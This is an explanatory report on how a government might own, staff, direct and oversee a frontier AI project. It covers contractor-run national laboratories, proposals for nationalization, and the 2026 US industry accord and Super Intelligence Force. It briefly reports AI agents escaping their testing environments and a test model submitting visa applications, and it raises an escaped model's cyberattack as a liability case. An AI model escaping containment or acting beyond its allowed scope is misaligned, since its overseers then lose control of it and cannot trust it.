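# Management and ownership structures for a state-backed frontier AI project

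## What has to be decided, and where government involvement stands

In a state-backed frontier project, a government owns, runs or directs a central effort to build the most capable AI systems. No such project exists. Private companies build the leading American systems, with their own staff and with money from investors and customers. Proposals for a state project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb. President Trump made the same comparison in his order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI (Federal Register, 2025).

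Comparing an AI project to the Manhattan Project leaves much of its structure undecided. The Army commanded the Manhattan Project, the government owned its plants, and a university and several industrial firms employed most of the people who worked there. Anyone who wants an AI version has to decide which of these features to copy, if any.

AI also raises difficulties that a bomb plant did not. Model weights are the numbers, billions of them or more, that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, and weights are easy to copy, so a government and a company can each hold the complete model. A training run is the computation that produces the weights, often lasting weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, for example to write code or do research,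 whether or not outsiders have access. Since a model can do useful or dangerous work from the day its training ends, a veto over public release alone does not cover internal deployment.

### Five questions in one

People who argue about the structure of such a project are arguing about five things at once:

1. Who owns the computers and the model weights?
2. Who employs the staff?
3. Who directs the work?
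4. Who can stop it?
5. Who bears the losses?

A government can answer each of these questions separately. Even the hardware and the weights can have different owners. A government could rent a company's data centre and keep the weights, or lend its own machines to a company that keeps the weights. The weights probably matter more, since whoever holds them can keep running the model after every contract has ended. The choice of employer determines researchers' pay, hiring rules and security vetting, and who decides their promotions.

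Directing the work means choosing what to build, when to start a training run and what the finished model is for. The power to stop work should be treated separately because the person with a deadline to meet has the strongest reason to keep going. A regulator, for example, can stop work without directing it. It also matters who bears the losses, because a party that stands to lose little has less reason to take care. Some losses are financial, as when a training run fails or a data centre goes out of date. Others fall on outsiders, as when a thief copies the weights or a system does damage.

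Most proposals use one of three arrangements. In the first, a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the state owns the site and equipment while an outside organisation employs the staff and runs the work. In the second, the government runs the project with its own employees. In the third, called soft nationalization, companies keep ownership and the government steers them through contracts, rules and legal pressure. The table gives the usual answers, though particular contracts can differ.

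| | Government-owned, contractor-operated | Run by the government itself | Companies under public direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owns computers and weights** | Government | Government | Companies |
| **Employs the staff** | Contractor | Government | Companies |
| **Directs the work** | A government agency, the sponsor, sets the mission; the contractor manages the daily work | The agency's own managers | Company managers, within limits that the government sets |
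| **Can stop it** | The sponsor, and the contractor where its contract allows | The head of the agency and those above | Company managers; the government only where a law or contract gives it the power |
| **Bears the losses** | Mostly taxpayers; the contractor risks its fee and its contract | Taxpayers | Shareholders first; the public, for harm that the companies cannot pay for |

Real cases may not fit a single column. For example, a government might pay a company to train a model on the company's own computers and then take the weights. Some proposals would give the public an equity stake in AI companies, which would shift part of the profits and losses to the public but keep the staff at the companies.

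### Three tests

The chapters below apply the same three tests to each arrangement to assess whether it would work, because knowing who holds which power is not enough to judge that.

Safety authority is the recognised power to delay or stop work because it is too dangerous. An engineer who could stop a training run but would be fired for doing so does not have safety authority, because the power is not recognised. The test also covers whether the power extends to training and internal deployment or only to release, and whether its holder can use it against the wishes of the person in charge.

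Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can inspect, correct and punish. An arrangement can provide one of these powers without the others. For example, an outside auditor may be able to inspect everything but have no power to order corrections. A legislature may be able to cut off funding but lack access to the secret files it would need to decide when to do so.

Technical competence is the ability of an organisation's own staff to build frontier systems, or to judge the work of those who do. Judging takes fewer people than building, but they have to be skilled enough to notice when a contractor is wrong.

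The tests can conflict. Civil-service hiring rules and fixed salary scales make public spending easier to check, but they can also drive away researchers an agency needs. Handing the hiring to a contractor may ease that problem, but it adds another layer between the people doing the work and the officials who answer for it. Safety authority also depends on competence, because an official who cannot follow the evidence will either approve everything or block work at random.

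### Where the United States stands in December 2026

The US government has taken over very little of what the five questions cover. Companies own the weights, employ the researchers, choose what to train and decide when to stop. In 2026, Washington has asked them only for information and promises.

In June, the government began asking developers to give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities, under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It asked for about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary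 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

On 29 September Trump signed a second order, and the heads of six companies joined him in signing an accord. The order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", but the legal definition stays the same for now (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Even the renaming has gone slowly, and in early December *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using the old term.

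The accord matters more for the question of control. The one-page document commits its signatories to internal safety controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The signatories are Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, and that the accord carried no penalties and no timeline. Trump has called it "morally binding". The White House was weighing whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026), but at the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’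 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to carry out the accord, and named four officials to lead it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and technology; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan reported that it has no budget and no statutory authority, so it cannot order a company to do anything. Only Congress, which has several frontier AI bills before it, could give the Force legal powers of its own.

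Its leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC can formally demand information, and has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Michael works for a department that can award or withhold contracts. Soft nationalization, if it came, would happen through pressure from agencies like these, which already have some power over the companies. Such pressure may make it hard for a company to tell a request from a threat, and for outsiders to tell who decided what.

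The Force first acted after a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications. Its leaders told developers to report such behaviour and correct it at once, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 15 October they adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the work is divided. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is responsible for building a system through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The president's science advisers are to report on the risks from AI in cybersecurity, in biology and in "model control and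 accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Clayton may instead let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

Deadlines were added to the accord on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

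Deadlines improve accountability slightly by making it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the company picks the auditor, and the accord has no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. The companies' own managers still have authority over safety, and the audits don't give the government any more staff who can judge a frontier model.

### How likely a government-led project is

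Predictions about future government involvement have varied widely. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast "some form of government AGI project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) by 2027 or 2028. The forecasting site Metaculus later put the chance that a government project develops transformative AI at 13%. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes an attempt to forecast more carefully, using a structured method and people who know how the US government works.

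The organisers brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for three hours. They used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which participants study the question, discuss it and revise their estimates if they wish, and the organisers then combine the numbers. The protocol builds on the older Delphi method but does not push the group towards a consensus, so it suits a question on which honest people may disagree.

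The organisers chose AIR-10 as a checkable milestone for the forecast. AIR-10 is a system that makes leading teams working on AI algorithms and designs progress ten times as fast. In principle, judges could test for it by comparing ten weeks of work by teams without any AI from after 2022 with one week of work by teams using the new system, without knowing which was which. The organisers counted a project as government-led only if the US government both decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model and acquires the finished model to deploy as it sees fit.

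This standard is demanding. It excludes an arrangement in which the president gets daily reports on a company's training run and may halt it but never acquires the model. It also excludes a law that requires companies to hand over a copy of certain models after training them. A project would still count if a company owned the computers, employed everyone and kept its own copy of the weights, as long as the government held the two powers in the definition. The September 2026 accord does not give the government either power.

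On average the participants put the chance at 34% that a government-led project builds the first AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. They divided the total among five forms:

| Form of project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The government leads a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| The government hires a single private contractor | 9% |
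| A government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
| The government nationalizes a company partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

The consortium and the single contractor make up 23 of the 34 points. Participants thought the government would prefer less coercive options that let it draw on private-sector talent, partly for ideological reasons and partly because it lacks expertise. The 4% for a government laboratory probably covers two of the three arrangements, since contractors run most of the US national laboratories. If a government-led project came first, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it.

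The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, so the project could be unlikely or more likely than not. With that much uncertainty, the differences between 4%, 4% and 3% are not meaningful. Participants' estimates barely changed after discussion. Their first and last estimates had an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean that the first estimates predicted the last ones perfectly. The participants may have thought hard beforehand, or three hours may have been too short to change their minds.

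Historical precedent did not narrow the range much either. The organisers supplied 35 American innovations, sorted into five classes. Government-led projects accounted for 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the past advances in AI. Someone who sees frontier AI as the next megaproject therefore starts from a base rate more than three times as high as someone who sees it as more AI research.

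The question also excluded cases where the government took control after a company had already reached AIR-10, so 34% may understate the chance that Washington ends up running a project. Participants worried that a tenfold speed-up in research would not be as obvious as a nuclear explosion, and that officials might not notice how close it was until it was too late to launch their own project. They also thought the difficulty of getting a large appropriation through Congress made a state project less likely, while military competition with China and the government's record of driving ambitious technology made one more likely.

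The workshop can support a case for preparing, and its organisers also concluded that neither a government-led project nor a purely private one is unlikely enough to ignore. It cannot rank the arrangements by merit, since officials may well choose a bad structure because it is the easiest to set up. The forms that participants thought most likely are also the ones that divide the five answers among several parties. In a consortium, the agency, the member companies and the owner of the data centre might each believe they had the final say over a training run, unless the contract already specified who did.

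## The case for a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor

Since the Second World War, the US government has relied on universities, non-profits and companies to run some of its most secret and dangerous sites. Under an AI version of this government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model, the government would own the computers and the weights.

Contractors carry out 90% of the Energy Department's mission, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026). GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that contractors run eight laboratories and factories for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons. They run each site under a long-term agreement called a management and operating contract.

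Most of the department's laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are contractor-run research bodies that serve a government sponsor long-term under special conflict-of-interest rules. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, is an FFRDC with a management and operating contract. Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, has the same kind of contract but is not an FFRDC. In early 2026, 12 agencies sponsored 41 FFRDCs (Gallo, 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). Together, the centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025 (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*). Several technology companies each spend more than that on data centres in a year.

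### How the contract works

Congress approves the funding, and the sponsor decides what the laboratory is for, which programmes it will run and how much each may spend. The sponsor and the operator write this into an agreement that lasts up to five years, and before renewing it the sponsor must review whether it still needs the laboratory. Under *Subpart 17.6* (2026) of the federal purchasing rules, officials should make sure that the government can intervene in the operator's technical and management decisions when necessary throughout a management and operating contract. The operator may not decide basic government policy or command federal staff.

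The operator then hires the workforce. Because these workers are not government employees, many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them. The operator is often a company that its parent organizations created for this one contract. If the department replaces it, most of the staff move to the new operator and keep working in the same buildings, so the department can change managers "without wholesale disruption of the laboratory", as the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* puts it.

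The government reimburses the laboratory's allowable costs, including salaries, electricity and equipment. The operator therefore needs little capital of its own and does not lose money when an experiment fails. Its profit comes from a fee. The department's standard clause, *970.5215-1 Total available fee* (2024), divides this fee into a base amount, which may be zero, and a performance amount. The sponsor can tie the performance amount to measurable targets, to its own judgement of how well the operator did, or to both.

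The operator of Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million in its yearly evaluation for fiscal 2025, according to the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs in *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) divides the available money among six goals. Nuclear weapons work accounted for $20.4 million, or 40%, and the operator earned 93% of it. Global nuclear security and scientific research accounted for 10% each, and the operator earned 95% of the first and 98% of the second. Operations and security, construction, and leadership made up the other 40%. The overall score implies that the operator earned a little over 86% of this last share, in a year when the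 agency noted unresolved security issues.

Operators at six of the other seven weapons sites earned between 89% and 92%, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. Either they performed almost equally well or the graders were reluctant to mark anyone down. Operators can lose more money when they are paid for meeting measurable targets. At Savannah River, which handles tritium for warheads, the operator earned about $13 million of the $32 million available for meeting its targets.

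Safety failures can also reduce the fee under another standard clause, *970.5215-3 Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2009), which makes payment depend on the operator meeting its environment, safety and health obligations. According to the Federal Register (1999), officials introduced a clause of this kind to stop operators from compromising safety to score well on other measures. But fees average less than 3.5% of annual operating costs across the department's FFRDCs, and less than 1% at the laboratories of its Office of Science. Losing a few million dollars would matter little to an AI company worth hundreds of billions.

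A nuclear accident could cost far more than any fee a contractor earns, and few organisations would run a plutonium plant if they had to pay the victims themselves. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore has the Energy Department indemnify its contractors, so the government pays the public's claims. Congress set the limit at $10 billion per accident in 2005 and linked it to inflation. The indemnity applies even if the operator was negligent. To keep some pressure on operators, the department can fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules.

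An FFRDC may get more access than other contractors to government staff and property, and to sensitive data, including other companies' confidential information. Because of this access, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires it to work in the public interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor and be "free from organizational conflicts of interest". A contractor has an organisational conflict of interest when its other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage.

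An FFRDC also may not use its access to compete with private firms, and it may work for agencies other than its sponsor only if the private sector cannot do the job. The ban on competing for federal contracts does not cover the laboratory's parent organisation or sister companies, which may still bid for other federal work under both the older rules and the interim text in *FAR Overhaul*. The rules are still changing. Officials issued interim texts in 2025 and have since begun formal rulemaking to replace the whole purchasing regulation, as Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore describe in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

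### What the first contractors asked for

The arrangement began as a wartime improvisation. The Army commanded the bomb project but could not staff it from its own ranks, and the government had no corps of nuclear physicists or chemical engineers. Contractors could recruit such people quickly and had managers who knew how to run large technical organisations.

The government chose the University of California to run Los Alamos. The university already employed the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, and held other contracts for atomic research. Scientists were used to working for universities, so having one as the employer made recruiting easier. The university wanted neither profit nor loss, and asked the government to cover its costs, including overheads, and to protect it from liability. Robert Underhill negotiated the contract for the university before anyone had told him what the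 laboratory was for. The university expected a temporary wartime job, but it ran Los Alamos alone until 2006.

DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the reactors and separation plants at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium. Its executives doubted that the process would work. Critics at Senate hearings in the 1930s had called the company a merchant of death for its profits on explosives in the First World War. DuPont therefore asked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It also gave up any claim to patents, insisted that the government indemnify it, and made clear that it wanted to leave after the war, which it did in 1946.

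Congress made the model permanent that year in the Atomic Energy Act. The Act allowed management contracts in order to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry", a passage quoted in the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*.

By 1949 the University of California wanted to give up Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that turned bomb designs into weapons a factory could produce. President Truman asked AT&T, the telephone company, to take it over, and called the job "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T ran Sandia for no fee and no profit until 1993.

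AT&T did have something at stake, because earlier in 1949 the Justice Department had sued to break off Western Electric, the manufacturing subsidiary that would hold the Sandia contract. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, pointed out that the government was asking for the company's help while trying to split up the organisation that made it useful. The Defense Department later pressed for a settlement, citing the company's military work, and AT&T kept Western Electric. A contractor that refuses a fee can still gain political goodwill, and an AI company facing regulators or lawsuits might value that more than the roughly $50 million offered at Livermore.

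### The argument for using it again

The strongest reason to use this structure is that the public keeps the dangerous asset when the contractor leaves. Los Alamos has had three operators since the start of 2006, and the federal government has owned its plutonium facility throughout. If the government owned the weights of a frontier model, it could decide where to store them and who could use them. It would not have to negotiate with a company's new owners after a takeover, or with its creditors after a bankruptcy. It could also transfer the weights taxpayers had paid for to another operator.

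Supporters want to combine government ownership with private hiring. The Energy Department says its contractors attract leading scientists who "likely would not work for a Government laboratory". AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap on most federal salaries. A contractor can offer more than the government can, but the government reimburses only reasonable costs, and a separate law limits how much of most contractor employees' pay it will cover.

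Supporters also argue that a contractor's scientists may find it easier to deliver bad news, because they do not report to a politician through a civil-service chain of command. The best example is in nuclear weapons, where the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess in writing each year whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. By law, the secretaries of energy and defence must pass these assessments to the president unchanged. A laboratory director could write a similar assessment of whether a frontier model was safe to use.

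This independence is limited because the federal government provides 98.4% of what FFRDCs spend on research and development, and the agency that receives the advice also grades the operator. The letters about warheads are influential partly because Congress requires them and forbids anyone to edit them. An ordinary contract would not give an AI laboratory's director the same protection.

The operator also does not always get the freedom to manage that supporters promise. In 2013 three think tanks from different parts of the political spectrum complained that Energy Department officials approved and double-checked decisions that laboratory managers should make. Gallo recounts that they pointed to the hundreds of federal employees in offices at the sites. The department's defenders can answer that it tightened control after real failures at Los Alamos and elsewhere. For an AI project, the speed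 and flexibility of a GOCO laboratory would therefore depend on how the sponsor behaves after the first serious accident, which no contract can settle in advance.

### Two proposals for AI

In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman, deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, argues for building on the Energy Department's laboratories. He thinks AI could use the institutions that grew out of the Manhattan Project, but he rejects a simple Manhattan Project for AI because private companies already have the expertise, intellectual property and investment.

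The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and its contracts let it bring in companies and universities. It has protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years. Three of its laboratories had built three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and it has the expertise and authority to help with the electricity that AI needs. Poneman also values that the laboratories can help competing firms without leaking one firm's secrets to another. Idaho National Laboratory already does this for companies designing new reactors, by signing confidentiality agreements and assigning a separate team of scientists to each design.

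Poneman would have the laboratories help companies develop AI and would also have them work on safety and governance. He also proposes a comprehensive law on the deployment, use and export of AI, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. He does not propose a single national project, a transfer of companies' weights to the government, or a laboratory that trains its own frontier model.

The case is stronger on secrecy and power than on computing. The department built its supercomputers mainly for scientific simulation. The fastest, El Capitan at Livermore, has about 45,000 main processors, and leading companies train on clusters several times that size. Poneman concedes that the department has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD planned new AI chips every year. Supervision is also a concern. Poneman writes that some 14,000 federal officials "at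 least theoretically" supervise more than 95,000 contractor staff.

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) at the Commerce Department in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Its staff would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, test American and foreign models for security problems, and help write international standards. They would also advise on which models and chips need export controls.

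This laboratory would not build frontier systems either. It would experiment on models others had trained, and might train small ones from scratch. The smaller version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The federation estimates that a single industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

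The laboratory would need a competent overseer, because a sponsor may set up an FFRDC only if the government has enough expertise to judge its work. The federation would give this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small group inside Commerce. But it argues that federal hiring rules and pay limits make it hard for CAISI to recruit, which is one of its reasons for wanting the FFRDC. If the new laboratory hired the best people available to the government, CAISI might struggle to check their work. The federation suggests that the two exchange staff, which would give CAISI more expertise but make it less impartial.

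Setting up the laboratory would take time. Recent FFRDCs took about 12 to 18 months to get from the first public notice to an operating contract or full operation. The interim rules may shorten the paperwork a little, since they require one public notice, at least 90 days ahead, rather than the three the federation describes.

Both proposals would improve the government's ability to judge frontier AI. But a government that wanted to own and direct the most capable system would need a much larger contract, and the Energy Department is the easiest place to put one. It says it is the only federal agency authorised to use management and operating contracts. Commerce could sponsor an FFRDC but would need another kind of contract or a new law. Every annual defence spending bill since 1993 has barred the Pentagon from creating new FFRDCs.

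### If an AI company ran the laboratory

If the Energy Department built a large data centre on one of its sites and hired an existing AI company to train frontier models there, the company would probably create a subsidiary for the contract, as Honeywell did to run Sandia.

The government would start with a good claim to the weights. The department's standard terms for these contracts give it ownership of software and technical data that the operator first produces under the contract. Weights may not clearly fit either category, so the contract should list them by name, along with intermediate copies saved during training. It should also cover what the company brings with it. If the company started from its own existing model, or used that model to generate training data, the new weights would contain work it had already paid for and might want to protect. Without a permanent licence to the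 code and methods needed to run and retrain the model, the government could own the weights and still be unable to change operators. The interim FFRDC rules require the sponsoring agreement to settle who owns capital assets when the relationship ends, so negotiators could address these issues there. They would also have to forbid the company to keep a copy of the weights.

Public ownership would make secrecy easier. Under the president's classification rules, officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or produces it, or if someone else produces it for the government. That excludes most of what AI companies now develop with their own money, but not weights that the government owns. Anyone who handled classified weights would need a security clearance, which normally requires US citizenship, so the company would have to leave many of its foreign researchers off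 the project or restrict them to unclassified work. The subsidiary would also need a clearance, and the parent would have to report foreign ownership, control or influence in a format the department specified in the Federal Register (2016). Large foreign investors could delay the contract or force changes in how the company governed the subsidiary.

Under an ordinary contract, the sponsor would approve the research programme and budget, and the operator would decide when to start a particular training run. That is probably too loose for a run that might produce a dangerous system. The contract could instead require a named federal official to sign off on each large run. The department already uses such approvals for much smaller hazards. At Livermore, the operator obtained permission from the department's field office to run high-temperature furnaces overnight. An AI contract could require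 separate signatures to begin a run, to continue after testing revealed a dangerous capability, and to start using the finished model inside the laboratory. The official would need staff who understood the evidence, and the parent company should have no power to start a run on its own.

Liability is the least settled part. The Price-Anderson indemnity covers nuclear accidents, so it would not pay for a cyberattack by an escaped model. The department's standard terms reimburse operators for many claims by outsiders, but only as far as Congress has provided money, and not where senior managers acted in bad faith or with wilful misconduct. A 1958 law also lets the president authorise certain agencies to indemnify defence contractors against unusually hazardous risks. An AI company would probably ask for more certainty than this, as DuPont did. Congress could write a capped AI indemnity with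 fines for breaking safety rules. Extending it to the parent company's use of what it had learned in its own products would be unwise, because taxpayers would then be insuring its commercial business.

### The operator's own models

A company that sells frontier models would have reasons to run the laboratory badly. It might put its best researchers on its own products, or steer the government's model away from uses that would take away its customers. Its employees would learn at public expense which methods worked, and could take that knowledge back to the company. If the laboratory also tested rivals' models, the company could learn their secrets.

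Even the nuclear weapons sites provide some support for this worry. In 2022 six NNSA employees reported that the sites got no "lasting benefit" from their operators' parent companies, whose interests might conflict with national security, according to Defense Daily's *Ditch Award Fees For Prime Contractors; M&O Parent Cos. of Little Help*. This is the view of a small internal panel, which saw paying annual fees as the main problem. The conflict would be sharper in AI, where the parent's main business would be the same as the laboratory's.

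The early contracts are weak evidence that such a conflict is manageable, because DuPont wanted to leave the nuclear business and AT&T sold telephone service. General Electric, which took over Hanford in 1946, is a closer comparison because it wanted to develop atomic power. The government agreed to build it a research laboratory near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York. The arrangement supplied the country with plutonium while also giving General Electric a head start in commercial reactors, and the company later became a leading seller of them. Taxpayers might accept a similar bargain in AI, but rival companies would have good reason to object.

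Poneman's example of Idaho National Laboratory does not answer the objection. Reactor companies can trust the laboratory with their designs because Battelle, the non-profit that leads its operator, does not sell competing reactors. OpenAI would be much less willing to give its model weights to a laboratory run by Anthropic or Google, however carefully the operator separated its teams.

FFRDC rules allow an industrial firm to be the operator if the laboratory is a separate unit, so an AI company could apply. Several of the rules would still need changing:

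| Current rule | Problem with an AI company as operator | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| The FFRDC must be free from organisational conflicts of interest | The parent sells the same kind of system that the laboratory builds | Allow a conflict only under strict safeguards, or make the parent stop building frontier models during the contract |
| The ban on competing for federal contracts does not cover the parent | The parent could use its position to sell its own models to the same agencies | Extend the ban to the parent's sales of frontier AI to the government |
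| The FFRDC may work for other agencies only if the private sector cannot do the job | Agencies could not use the laboratory's model for tasks that commercial models can do | Let agencies use the model for purposes that Congress lists |
| The FFRDC may not engage in quantity production unless a law authorises it | Running the model for thousands of officials might count as production | Have Congress authorise large-scale use, or rule it out |

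The sponsor would also have to show that existing sources cannot meet its need effectively. This could be hard to show if the operator's parent company sells frontier models. The sponsor would do better to define its need as a model that the government owns and keeps secure, which no company now supplies. The codified guidance on management and operating contracts describes the work as at least "substantially separate" from the contractor's other business. The interim rewrite omits this description, so an AI company might qualify more easily, even though separation matters most for such a contractor.

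Safeguards could reduce the conflict without removing it. The company could keep separate staff and computers for the laboratory, and its researchers could agree not to work on the parent's models for a year or two after leaving. The government has accepted managed conflicts before. According to CustomsMobile's *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the Defense Department may not fund an FFRDC if a member of the centre's board also sits on the board of a for-profit defence contractor, unless the department has approved a conflict-of-interest policy. A researcher's conflict is harder to manage than a director's, however, because stepping out of a discussion would not remove the researcher's knowledge of how to train a better model.

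An operator with no commercial models, such as a university, a non-profit or a new company formed for the contract, would have less of a conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists suggests universities and non-profits for its proposed laboratory, which seems right for testing models. But to train a frontier system, such an operator would first need to hire people from the AI companies, and it might start well behind them. A government in a hurry would be tempted to hire the company with the best model and promise to deal with the conflict later. By then the company would know more about the laboratory than the government did, and would be hard to replace.

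## The case for a project the government runs itself

A government that doubts it can police a contractor's conflicts of interest could run the project with its own staff instead. Few of the best-known proposals for a state AI project recommend this. Several invoke the Manhattan Project, but most of those would leave the research to companies.

### What the proposals would set up

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts a government project in *IV. The Project*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading AI companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. The project could be a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, set up through defence contracts. He compares this arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and writes that it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization",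 though it might. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay for chips and power, and he suggests the Senate should confirm key officials. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian uses of the technology.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that his plan is "unprecedentedly privatized" compared with nuclear weapons, for which companies make components but the government never lets them possess an assembled weapon. He leaves open who would own the weights and whether officials could overrule their corporate partners.

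Harris and Harris (2025) considered the practical problems in more detail in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. If one department had to oversee a national project, they would choose the Department of Energy, with support from the intelligence agencies and others. They mention that the department could, as one option, sponsor a consortium of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs).

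Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some who work in government, thought the government would manage such a project badly day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to high-level supervision and to close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The AI companies would supply the technical expertise in a public-private partnership.

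They also doubt that Congress would pay for everything. The largest data-centre companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Under their plan, investors would keep paying for more capable models and receive the profits from any that the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight. This would save public money but also give investors a reason to press for an early decision that a model was safe to sell.

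The phrase "Manhattan Project-like program" comes from the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. All 12 members voted for the report. Its first key recommendation was that Congress fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Specifically, the report recommended that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

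Neither action puts a researcher on the government payroll. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the method to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project also relied on contracts with industry. However, the recommendation does not require that project's military command or government-owned plants.

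Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They would turn the two companies into government agencies if investors abandoned them, and separate each company's research from its data centres. The government would manage the research "akin to national labs", with oversight from Congress and civil-service pay for researchers. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges.

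This proposal comes closest to a project that the government runs itself, despite the comparison with national laboratories, most of which are run by contractors.

Spencer Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, called for public seizure of the industry in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners "should get nothing". A year earlier, in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he had suggested that the military could take operational control of data centres when the companies ran short of money. He wrote that he did not have a full programme and asked socialist defence experts to draw up the plans.

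### Why the state should give the orders

The security argument starts from the companies' weak defences. In November 2024, Harris and Harris visited a working AI data centre with former special forces operators. One operator said that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The head of security at the site, which was worth about $2 billion, thought repairs would take at least six months. A researcher at one AI company told them that staff joked about working at "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on the whole company.

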